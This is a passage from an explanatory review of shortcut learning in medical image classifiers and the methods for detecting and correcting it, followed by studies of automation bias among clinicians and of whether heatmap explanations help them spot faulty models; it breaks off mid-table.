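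OSCAR, the method that Achara and colleagues developed, starts from a suspected attribute, such as sex, and looks for the parts of the image through which it affects the diagnosis. It compares three networks: the one under test, one trained for the same diagnosis on balanced data, and one trained to predict sex. For each network, the program divides the heatmaps into regions, ranks the regions by importance in every image and takes the median rank of each region. It then calculates

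ρ = corr(e_test, e_sex)

where e_test is the part of the tested network's ranking that a straight-line prediction from the balanced network's ranking leaves unexplained, and e_sex is the same for the sex network. A high ρ means that the tested network departs from the balanced one in the same regions that help to identify sex. Multiplying the two standardised leftovers for one region gives that region's contribution, which the program can display as a map.

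On chest X-rays in which sex almost perfectly predicted the diagnosis, ρ was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network and how the image was divided. It fell towards zero as the training data became more balanced. The contributing regions were spread widely over the chest, perhaps because breast tissue casts a broad shadow. OSCAR needs aligned images, heatmaps that reflect what the network uses, and enough balanced data to train the comparison network.

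A shortcut can be hard to remove even after it has been located. Achara and colleagues reduced the influence of the suspect regions when the network classified new images. On photographs of faces, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 20.8% to 74.8% for one CNN. On chest X-rays, it rose only from 25.9% to 30.3% for the same design and fell from 34.6% to 33.4% for another.

Fel and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, used a language model to search for shortcuts. They split the internal values of a chest X-ray network into 12,288 features and kept the 120 that best separated patients with a pneumothorax from those without. Claude Opus 5.5 then scored how likely each was to be irrelevant to the disease. It picked out chest drains, heart-monitor leads, printed text and image borders.

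In the training set, every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain and nobody else did. An ordinary classifier was 33.3% accurate in its worst group, and training on balanced data raised this to 56.0%. Several versions that penalised reliance on features flagged by the language model matched or exceeded 56.0%. The language model was given no drain labels, but the researchers used them to choose the settings, so the process was not fully automatic. Each test group had only 25 patients, and 56% would still be far too low for clinical use.

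### Rebalancing and separating features

The simplest correction is to rebalance the training data. Suppose 1,000 X-rays come from 475 men with fluid around the lungs, 475 women without it, 25 women with it and 25 men without it. Using each X-ray from the two small groups 19 times in training gives all four groups equal weight, so sex no longer predicts the diagnosis. But the network then trains on the same 50 patients repeatedly and may memorise them.

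Other methods try to separate signs of disease from the confounder inside the network. The network divides its internal values into two parts, z₁ for the disease and z₂ for the confounder, and training minimises

L = L_class + λ D(z₁, z₂)

where L_class is the average loss for predicting both, D measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other, and λ sets how much that counts. Müller and Berens compared three choices of D. They also tested adversarial training, in which a second classifier tries to predict the confounder from the internal values while the main network learns to make it fail. The table gives average AUCs.

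| Correction | X-rays, sex unrelated to disease | X-rays, link reversed | Retinal scans, link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.82 |

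Rebalancing alone did almost as well as anything else on the X-rays, so a developer has good reason to try it first. Adding distance correlation helped more on the retinal scans. Mutual information worked well without rebalancing, but training with it on the X-rays took 52 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing.

Maximum mean discrepancy made the ordinary X-ray results worse. Müller and Berens suggest that it may be sensitive to how the internal values are distributed. A more basic problem is that the measure is zero whenever z₁ and z₂ have the same distribution, even if they are exact copies of each other, so a low value does not mean that they are independent.

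All these methods need a known confounder, training images labeled for it, and at least a few patients who break the pattern. Müller and Berens also warn that a network may switch to another shortcut once training suppresses the first.

### Learning from a specialist teacher

Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) proposes a version in which the teacher is trained on a small set of images chosen to be free of the shortcut, and the student on a much larger set that contains it. The student's loss rises when it gets a label wrong and when its probabilities differ from the teacher's, whether at the middle layers or at the output.

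Boland and colleagues tested this method on chest X-rays, skin photographs and synthetic brain scans. It did consistently better than ordinary training, and in many cases about as well as training on unbiased data, even on images from outside sources. Matching the middle layers worked better than matching only the final output. The large training set needs no shortcut labels, so the method is attractive where records are poor. But the teacher may pass on any unnoticed shortcut in the small set.

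### Corrections that failed

Delzer and Bender tested five ways to repair a network that had already learned a shortcut. They used only 1,000 images per dataset for most tasks, with eight training images in each rare group. Two of the methods begin with a linear classifier, which can be an SVM, or a similar calculation that finds the direction v in which the network's internal values change when the shortcut is present. Projection then replaces the internal values a with

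a′ = a − v(v·a) + v(v·z)

where v has length 1 and z is the average for images without the shortcut. If v is (1, 0), a is (5, 3) and z is (1, 2), the result is (1, 3), so every image gets the same value in the shortcut's direction. The penalty method instead retrains the network to respond less to changes in that direction.

A third method retrains only the last layer on a balanced subset, and a fourth gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss. In counterfactual distillation, an image generator alters each picture until the network's prediction changes, and a teacher judges whether the disease has changed. If it hasn't, the altered picture is added to the training data with its original label.

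The table shows the percentage accuracy averaged over the four groups. The follicle task was to judge the maturity of ovarian follicles, with their size as the shortcut.

| Correction | Cancer, two rare groups | Cancer, one rare group | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 75.4 | 72.5 |
| Last layer retrained | 63.2 | 81.8 | 82.7 |
| More weight on the worst group | 72.6 | 81.0 | 79.2 |
| Projection | 72.1 | 81.5 | 76.6 |
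| Penalty | 81.3 | 75.1 | 79.8 |
| Counterfactual distillation | 78.7 | 75.4 | 83.9 |

Counterfactual distillation gave the best average in six of the nine dataset versions tested. It and the penalty method were the two most successful methods overall, but neither improved the average when only one group of cancer images was rare. With counterfactual distillation, accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

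All the methods except counterfactual distillation also need labels showing which images contain the shortcut. When SpRAy supplied these labels for the follicles, the penalty method's average fell to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's. A developer therefore needs to repeat the subgroup tests after every correction, on patients whose data were not used to choose it.

### What clinicians contribute

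Most of these tests start with a suspicion, which clinicians can help form because they know how patients and images move through a hospital. A radiologist noticed the problem with chest drains. In *Mask of Truth*, a heatmap for an enlarged heart highlighted a pacemaker as well as the heart. Pacemakers may be more common in these patients, but they are not a sign of an enlarged heart. Clinicians are less help with scanner noise or subtle signs of sex, which they usually cannot see.

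Clinicians can also judge whether a feature is medically relevant. The correct criterion for follicle maturity is the number and arrangement of cell layers, although follicle size looks like a reasonable sign and usually agrees with the label. Software can detect that a network relies on size, but it cannot determine whether size is the right criterion.

The results are weaker evidence for such expert feedback than they appear. The teacher in Delzer and Bender's experiments was another network trained on balanced data rather than a doctor. It judged four altered versions of each training and validation image, or 4,000 images for a dataset of 1,000. At five seconds each, a clinician would need more than five hours and would make mistakes from fatigue.

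Clinicians also need to check the reference diagnoses and the images. The resident's X-rays included one too blurred to diagnose easily and one whose lung mask extended outside the chest. In external validation, reviewing only the cases where the classifier and the label disagree can raise the measured accuracy but never lower it, because a case where both missed a disease still counts as correct. Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of the cases where the two agree.

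## Whether clinicians notice when the classifier is wrong

Hospitals usually rely on doctors to catch faults that remain after testing, but catching a fault can mean three things. A radiologist may reject one wrong output, such as a false alarm on a patient's X-ray. They may recognise a systematic error, such as the program missing pneumothoraces in patients without a chest drain. Or they may make the right decision about a patient without noticing that the program was wrong.

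A doctor's decision about a patient does not reliably show whether the doctor noticed the classifier's error. A doctor who never looks at the output can diagnose the patient correctly and learn nothing about the program. A doctor may also recognize a false alarm but order another scan anyway, for fear of a lawsuit. Most experiments record only the decision about each patient, so they give little direct evidence on whether clinicians spot a pattern of errors.

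The best-studied obstacle to noticing errors is automation bias, which can lead a clinician to accept a false alarm or overlook disease that the program did not mark. A clinician may overlook disease without consciously deciding to trust the program, by searching less.

### Disease that the program did not mark

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marked suspicious spots on mammograms long before deep networks took over the task. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) describes an early experiment in which 20 readers used the software's output to help judge 60 sets of mammograms, 30 of them with cancer. The researchers chose cases so that the output was wrong for half of the cancers. The results were unexpected, so they asked 19 other readers to judge the same cases without the software.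 Average sensitivity was higher without it, and the gap was widest for the cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly. The second group may have been more skilled, which could also explain the higher sensitivity and perhaps the wider gap on difficult cancers.

Later laboratory work found a similar pattern, which *The message matters* calls the over-reliance effect. People miss fewer cancers when the software marks them correctly, but they are more likely to miss a cancer that the software fails to mark than if they had no software.

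In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, interpreted 60 cases while a device tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they interpreted the same cases again with prompts from Lunit, a modern commercial program. The program had missed the cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14. It was right about the remaining 32, of which 26 had cancer.

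On the 14 cancers that the program missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the program to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to five or six. The readers also made fewer fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second on these cases, 0.44 with the program compared with 0.47 without it.

That drop of only about 6% seems too small to account for losing almost half of the cancers that readers had found alone. Some readers may have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because the program had not marked it. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* separates finding a mass from deciding what it is. In one of its experiments, participants were more likely to mistake a cancer for a harmless mass when the software's mark was wrong. Similar experiments from the same laboratory did not always find this.

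A narrower search can also help when the program is right. In another eye-tracking study of mammography, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues found that radiologists using a program spent more time on the lesions and looked at less of the breast.

Pathologists also sometimes miss cancers that a program has missed. Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, asked eight pathologists to diagnose 115 slides of throat tissue with and without a program. The possible diagnoses were healthy tissue, low-grade or high-grade dysplasia (abnormal cells that may become cancer) and invasive carcinoma. The program missed six of the 39 carcinomas. When using the program, the pathologists still recognised the carcinoma in 29 of their 48 readings of those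 six slides, or about 60%.

They missed it in the other 19 readings, but the program did not necessarily cause all of these errors. Some of the slides were difficult for anyone, because the tissue had been cut at an angle or crushed. In five of the 19 readings, the same pathologist diagnosed the carcinoma correctly when working without the program. These five are the clearest cases of harm and make up less than 2% of the 312 assisted readings of carcinomas.

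The screen showed a low confidence score for all six slides, but Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues report that the less experienced pathologists did not take it into account. Two of them accepted predictions of healthy tissue or low-grade dysplasia, while two specialists in head and neck pathology chose high-grade dysplasia. The specialists were also wrong, but their answer was closer to the correct diagnosis and less likely to leave the patient untreated.

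### False alarms

In the mammography study, the program wrongly suspected cancer in 14 healthy women, but readers cleared more of them with the program than without it. Median specificity on these cases rose from 21% to 39%, which means a typical reader correctly cleared three of the women alone and five or six with the program. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy woman whose mammogram six of the ten readers marked as suspicious without the program. Only two did so with the program, although it displayed three prompts.

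Oddly, readers were less suspicious when the program raised a false alarm. The three prompts had scores of only 10% to 35%, and readers may have found such low scores reassuring. Another possible explanation is the order of the experiment, since everyone used the program in the second round. If readers had become more reluctant to recall women by then, their sensitivity would have fallen and their specificity risen even without the program. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because their eye movements changed only on cases where the program was wrong.

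News reports disagree about which cases produced one of those changes, a drop in average fixation time from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. AuntMinnie attributes it to the cases with missed cancers. Taib and colleagues attribute it to the false alarms, both in their abstract and in a passage from the full paper about a "more superficial review" of false prompts, which Hall (2026) quotes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. The readers therefore paused less often on images with missed cancers and more briefly on those with false alarms. Dismissing prompts still took time, as median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases with no prompts to 34 seconds for those with four or more.

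False alarms did more harm in a study of brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst, on scans of 20 patients. In ten of the patients, a commercial program had marked at least one harmless loop or branch of a blood vessel as an aneurysm. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the program and once without. They used the program for half the cases in the first session and the other half in the second, so a general change between sessions could not easily explain the results.

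The radiologists gave the harmless vessels higher suspicion ratings when the program had marked them. Radiologists with no more than a year's experience in brain imaging were affected most. They recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of the false findings with the program and for nine without it. The experiment may have strengthened the effect, because the radiologists first saw five examples in which the program was right and were told to look at its marks before the original images.

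The same program also raised sensitivity across all nine radiologists from 88% to 97% and cut the average reading time from 179 to 136 seconds, while specificity stayed at 79%. The least experienced radiologists found 69% of the aneurysms alone and all of them with the program, but their use of it also led to more unnecessary MRI scans.

In practice, most alarms of this kind are false. Kim and colleagues assume that 2% of people have an aneurysm and that a program has a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 83.5%. They calculate that 11.3% of its alarms would be true, but they divided the true alarms by the false ones instead of by all alarms. The correct figure under their assumptions is 10.1%. A radiologist who dismissed every alarm would be right about nine times in ten but would miss every aneurysm the program found. A high rate of rejected alarms therefore does not by itself show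 that a radiologist can tell which ones are false.

Radiologists may order a further test even when they recognise a false alarm. Two of the radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted that it was an aneurysm. One added that referring doctors become uneasy when they hear of a positive result from the program, so radiologists have to justify disagreeing with it.

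### Wrong categories and the effect of experience

The largest drop in accuracy comes from an experiment that gave radiologists a complete suggested assessment of each mammogram. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggested categories came from an AI program, but the researchers had chosen them. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

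The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category. It also shows how often Kim and colleagues' readers were certain that a falsely marked vessel was not an aneurysm, out of 30 ratings in each group. The two studies defined experience differently, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Experience | Mammograms, right suggestion | Mammograms, wrong suggestion | False aneurysms ruled out alone | False aneurysms ruled out with the program |
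|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups of mammogram readers did almost equally well. When the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced readers chose the right category for two or three of the 12 mammograms, and the most experienced for five or six. The least experienced readers also moved further towards wrong suggestions that were too high.

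These percentages compare mammograms that had right suggestions with mammograms that had wrong ones. Right suggestions may have raised the first figure as well as wrong ones lowering the second, so the gap doesn't measure how much a wrong suggestion reduces an unaided reader's accuracy. A wrong category also isn't the same as a missed cancer, because neighbouring categories can lead to similar care. Still, the gap is too large to dismiss. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six breast radiologists also followed wrong advice in a simulation with 200 mammograms.

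*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment that gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it to either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be the ordinary difficulty of rejecting advice when one is unsure.

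Experience seems to protect readers better against false alarms than against missed disease. Kim and colleagues' most experienced readers ruled out as many false aneurysms with the program as without it, while the experienced readers in the eye-tracking study had their detections fall by almost half when the program missed a cancer. This may be because an expert can examine and reject a false mark but has no mark to prompt a closer look at a missed cancer. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. Kim and colleagues did not study missed aneurysms, although many of their readers trusted the program to find every aneurysm.

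The evidence on experience is also limited. Kim and colleagues had only three radiologists in each group, so one unusually cautious person could change the result. They found a significant change only in the least experienced group, but that does not prove that the groups differ. In a much larger experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, neither radiologists' characteristics nor their accuracy without AI predicted how much the AI would affect them.

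### Radiologists who give the program too little weight

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran that experiment with 227 radiologists and reached an apparently opposite conclusion about automation bias. The radiologists estimated the probability of several conditions on chest X-rays from 324 patients. Sometimes they also saw a deep network's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The network was real and made its usual errors. Before starting, the radiologists learned how accurate it was and saw 50 examples of its output.

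Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy against the average opinion of five chest specialists. The network had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its output brought the radiologists' estimates 18.3% closer to the network's but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4.0%.

Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. The radiologists did better with the network's output when it gave a condition a very low probability, and worse when the probability was in the middle of the range. The output also helped radiologists who would have been unsure without it, but those who would have been confident, and usually right, that the patient did not have the condition made worse judgments with it.

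To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how the radiologists combined the network's output with their own judgement. In simplified form, the model is

log O = b · log L + d · log H

H is the odds of disease according to the radiologist alone, and O is the odds after the radiologist sees the network's output. L is the probability of that output in patients with the disease divided by its probability in patients without it. If a radiologist combined the evidence correctly, b and d would both equal 1. Agarwal and colleagues define automation bias as b greater than d, which means giving the network too much weight relative to one's own judgement. They found that b was less than d, which they call automation neglect.

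They also found that the radiologists mistakenly treated the network's output as independent evidence, although both had examined the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability of pneumonia at 20%, which is odds of 0.25. The network's output is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in others. Multiplying the radiologist's odds by four gives odds of 1, or a probability of 50%. But the network responded partly to the same shadow, which the radiologist has already counted. Among patients with such a shadow, the output might be only 1.5 times as common in those with pneumonia, so the correct odds would be 0.375, or a probability of 27%.

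Suppose the radiologist gives the network only half the proper weight (b = 0.5) and also ignores the overlap. The odds are multiplied by the square root of four, or two, and the probability becomes 33%, which is still too high even though the radiologist gives the network too little weight.

The conflict with the other experiments is therefore smaller than it looks. Studies of automation bias focus on wrong outputs, while Agarwal and colleagues estimated the average weight that radiologists gave to all outputs, right and wrong. Someone who gave every output half its proper weight would seem too trusting in a test made up of wrong outputs and too sceptical in a test made up of right ones. The pathologists followed some wrong predictions, but they also rejected a correct prediction of carcinoma in 15 readings, and most of these predictions had high confidence scores. They disagreed with the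 program in 32% of cases, but only about 30% of those disagreements corrected an error.

Merely encouraging doctors to be more sceptical could therefore do harm. They need to know which outputs to doubt, and the average weight they give to a program doesn't show whether they can identify those outputs. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence better, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the network alone. That conclusion depends on the five specialists' opinion being a good standard. The results held up under several other ways of setting the standard, but none of these established what each patient had.

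### From test sets to ordinary practice

None of these experiments reproduced ordinary work. The supposed program in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment was wrong in 30% of the test cases, and Lunit was wrong in 47% of the cases that Taib and colleagues selected. Both figures are far above the error rates of programs in clinical use. Sánchez takes the results as evidence that readers are susceptible, but not as a measure of how large the effect is in routine screening. The wrong decisions also had no consequences for patients. Evidence is scarce outside a few specialties. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, no comparable experiment has exposed ultrasound operators to deliberately wrong suggestions during live scanning.

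Such conditions could make the problem look either worse or better than it is. Readers who see many errors may learn to distrust a program, and so be more alert than they would be with one that is nearly always right. They may also look harder because they know researchers are testing them. In the eye-tracking study, two-thirds of the cases had cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in screening. Wolfe, a Harvard Medical School professor quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), notes that readers miss more disease as it becomes rarer. On the other hand, researchers selected cases where the program fails, so the average patient faces much less risk than the results might suggest.

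Researchers accept these drawbacks because they know the correct answers in a reader study from the start, so they can measure how often readers miss a cancer, which they cannot do in routine practice. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* explains that radiologists in a clinical trial do not know they have missed a cancer unless it appears on a later scan or causes symptoms.

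Suppose that 100 women who attend screening have cancer and the program misses 15 of them. At the rates in the 2026 eye-tracking study, unaided readers would find about 11 of those 15 cancers and aided readers about 6. To make up for this, aided readers would have to find at least five more of the other 85 cancers than unaided readers. If unaided readers found 68 of the 85, aided readers would need to find 73, which would raise sensitivity on these cancers from 80% to 86%.

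A gain of that size is possible. The pathologists' program also missed about 15% of the carcinomas, yet the pathologists' overall sensitivity for carcinoma rose from 82.7% to 88.8% when they used it. Sánchez cites a large Swedish screening trial in which AI-supported reading found more cancers than standard reading. Even if screening with AI finds more cancers overall, a woman is worse off if her radiologist misses a cancer that he or she would have found without it.

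The figure of five extra missed cancers is only an illustration, because it depends on which cancers the program misses. Taib and colleagues' readers found most of the 14 cancers on their own, so these must have been visible to a person. Other cancers are invisible to everyone at screening. When Kelly and colleagues also counted cancers that appeared within 39 months of screening, Google's mammography program had detected 54.1% and the first human reader 43.7%. The program had therefore missed nearly half, but readers could not have found 71% of those on their own, so the program's failure to flag them did no further harm.

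### Recognising a systematic fault

Even a clinician who rejects many wrong outputs may not notice that they have something in common. The experiments so far give little evidence on this. Dratsch and colleagues asked radiologists how accurate they thought the program was, and in a survey after Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, 16% of participants thought the network was inaccurate. Neither measure shows whether a radiologist knew which patients the program got wrong. Jabbour and colleagues came closer to testing this by showing clinicians deliberately biased programs, in an experiment that also tested explanations.

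Users of one program outside imaging did not recognise how badly it performed. Sánchez describes software for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone tested it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that the software had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez points out that doctors see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge from them how a program performs across a population.

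Radiologists face the same difficulty. Suppose a radiologist interprets 5,000 screening mammograms a year, 40 of them from women with cancer, and the program usually misses six of the 40. A software update then doubles this to 12. If the radiologist finds 39% of the cancers that the program misses, as in the eye-tracking study, he or she will notice about five misses a year instead of about two. The other cancers are diagnosed months or years later, perhaps at another hospital. The radiologist could easily attribute three extra cases in a year to chance.

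A rise in false alarms would be much easier to notice. If the update raised the share of women flagged from 5% to 10%, the same radiologist would see 250 extra alarms a year, or about five a week. Doctors are therefore more likely to complain about a program that has become too sensitive than about one that has begun to miss cancers. In an editorial on the eye-tracking study, quoted by Hall, the breast radiologist Paola Clauser warned that even experienced colleagues used to a good program might overlook a change after a software update.

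Automation bias is also hard for doctors to notice in themselves. In the opinion article *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, breast radiologist Pesapane calls it "invisible from the inside", unlike tiredness. A radiologist who searched less because the screen showed no prompts has no reason to remember the case. The radiologist who spotted the chest drain problem was reviewing many of a network's mistakes together, not reading X-rays one by one in a busy clinic.

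## Whether explanations help clinicians see the fault

A radiologist who sees only a diagnosis and a percentage is unlikely to work out that a program relies on chest drains or side markers. An explanation is supposed to reveal this, usually through a heatmap, a coloured overlay meant to show which parts of the image influenced the output. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, FDA guidance asks developers to make a program's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it.

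*Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 46 radiologists and trainees. Most said they wanted explanations so that they could trust and have confidence in the program. Another common reason was to check the features behind an output. These two aims conflict if an explanation raises trust even when the program is wrong.

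### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, is a widely used way to make heatmaps from a CNN. It starts from the feature maps in the network's last convolutional layer. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, used a chest X-ray network with 1,024 of these maps, each a grid of seven by seven values. The method then has four steps:

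1. The program calculates the gradient of the pneumonia score y for every value in every map, which is how fast y would change if that value rose slightly.
2. It averages the gradients within each map k to get one weight, αₖ.
3. It multiplies each map by its weight, adds the results and replaces negative totals with zero.
4. It enlarges the small grid to the size of the X-ray and colours it.

In symbols, with Aᵏ for map k and Z for the number of positions in a map,

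αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ and heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Suppose a tiny network has two maps with four positions each. The first responds to haze and has a weight of 0.5, and the second responds to normal blood vessels and has a weight of −0.5.

| Position | Haze map | Vessel map | Weighted sum | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0 | 3 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Upper right | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Lower left | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
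| Lower right | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The heatmap highlights only the upper right. The vessels in the upper left counted against pneumonia, but the heatmap leaves them blank because the third step removes negative values.

The heatmap is coarse. In a 224-pixel image, each cell of a seven-by-seven grid covers 32 by 32 pixels, or a 5 cm square on an X-ray 35 cm wide. Most software also rescales the colours so that the highest value is always red, which can make the heatmap for a barely positive X-ray look as striking as the one for an obvious positive.

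A heatmap shows where the network found something, but not what it found. A chest drain lies in the same part of the chest as the trapped air it removes. A network that detects drains could therefore produce nearly the same heatmap as one that detects the air, and either would reassure a radiologist.

*Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* uses heatmaps made by occlusion, in which the program covers one part of the image at a time and records how much the output changes.

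### What an SVM weight map shows

A linear SVM has one weight for each measurement, so explaining it doesn't require gradients. If the measurements are the voxels of a brain scan, researchers can colour each voxel by its weight to make a map that is the same for every patient. An SVM with a Gaussian kernel has no such map, because a brighter voxel may raise one patient's score and lower another's.

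*On the Interpretation of Weight Vectors of Linear Models in Multivariate Neuroimaging* (Haufe et al., 2014) explains that a linear classifier may give a region a large weight only because the region helps it cancel noise elsewhere. A strongly coloured region on a map of these weights is therefore not necessarily diseased.

Suppose the brightness of region 1 is s + n, where s is 1 in patients and −1 in healthy people, and n is a scanner effect that varies from scan to scan. The disease does not affect region 2, so its brightness is just n. A patient scanned when n is 3 has brightness values of 4 and 3. A healthy person scanned when n is 5 has values of 4 and 5. Region 1 is equally bright in both, but subtracting region 2 gives 1 for the patient and −1 for the healthy person. The SVM therefore gives the regions weights of 1 and −1, and the map of these weights colours the healthy region as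 strongly as the diseased one.

A diseased region can also have small weights. If ten voxels carry exactly the same sign of disease, the SVM spreads the weight equally among them because training penalizes large weights. Each voxel then gets a tenth of the weight it would get if it carried the sign alone.

Haufe and colleagues proposed converting the weights β into a pattern that shows how strongly each measurement varies with the score:

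a = Sβ / (βᵀSβ)

S contains the variances and covariances of the measurements. In the example, the pattern is 1 for region 1 and 0 for region 2, so only the diseased region stands out.

Although the pattern is a better guide to the disease, the weights better show how the SVM could fail. The SVM uses region 2, so a new scanner that brightened only that region would shift every patient's score. A clinician looking only at the pattern would not know that region 2 affects the diagnosis, but one looking at the weight map might mistake the noise correction for a shortcut. Heatmaps based on gradients can mislead in the same way as the weight map, since the gradient of a linear classifier is its list of weights.

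### Heatmaps that pointed at bone and body fat

Jabbour and colleagues published the largest direct test with clinicians in 2023. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge from symptoms, test results and chest X-rays whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause of each patient's acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, everyone saw two patients without a model's prediction, then six with one, and finally one with advice from an imaginary colleague. Three of the six predictions came from ordinary models and three from deliberately biased ones. A random half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

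One biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. The University of Michigan explains that the researchers had trained it to predict age and presented it as a pneumonia model, so its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Another model was biased towards finding heart failure in overweight people, and its heatmaps highlighted body fat, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

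Without a program, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how many percentage points it changed with each kind of model.

| Model | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

A fall of 11.3 points in accuracy means about one extra wrong answer in every nine. It came mainly from lower specificity, so the clinicians were accepting false alarms. With the biased models, the heatmaps improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps could therefore have had no benefit, or they could have reversed more than half of the fall. Even at the top of that range, the clinicians would have been about 4 points less accurate than with no program.

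Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the heatmaps obviously wrong and had expected clinicians to notice. Some may not have known how to interpret a heatmap, and others may have rationalised it, since thin bones are common in frail patients who are prone to pneumonia. The experiment is good evidence that clinicians often accept a wrong output despite an odd heatmap. But each clinician saw only three biased predictions, in an online survey, so it is weaker evidence about whether someone who used the same biased program for months would eventually recognise the pattern.

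### Known and unknown shortcuts

The clinicians in that experiment had the advantage of seeing heatmaps that highlighted the shortcut. Heatmaps often would not do this, because each one explains a single output for a single image. If a network relies on a hospital's tag, a heatmap of an untagged X-ray has no tag to highlight.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between known and unknown shortcuts. Someone who suspects that a model relies on a tag in the X-rays can choose tagged images and check whether the heatmap highlights the tag. Someone who doesn't suspect this has to come across a tagged image by luck and then realise that the highlighted area is irrelevant.

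In one study, researchers trained networks to estimate bone age from children's hand X-rays, with a hospital tag on the images of all children who had not reached puberty. They counted a network as faulty if adding the tag to other images changed its answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time. They then compared heatmaps using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

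On tagged images, the faulty network's heatmaps had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The heatmaps of a sound network that ignored the tag still had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the same map, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the network uses it. When the shortcut was a blurred background, none of the heatmap methods revealed it reliably, even to someone looking for it.

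On untagged images, three of the four methods produced heatmaps with similarity scores of only 0.35 to 0.39 between the faulty and the sound network. These scores count as weak similarity under Adebayo and colleagues' own guide, so the heatmaps did differ. The researchers still conclude that the methods could not reveal an unknown shortcut. A hospital would struggle to use this difference to find the fault, because it has only one network and no sound version to compare it with. Two sound networks might also differ this much.

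They also asked 200 people to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The results may not carry over to clinicians and scans, because the images were of dogs and about half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants saw a heatmap, a concept score (how much the output depends on a feature the user names), a list of influential training images, or no explanation. Only some participants learned beforehand that the classifier might use a shortcut. The table gives the median ratings.

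| Explanation | Sound, not warned | Faulty, not warned | Sound, warned | Faulty, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
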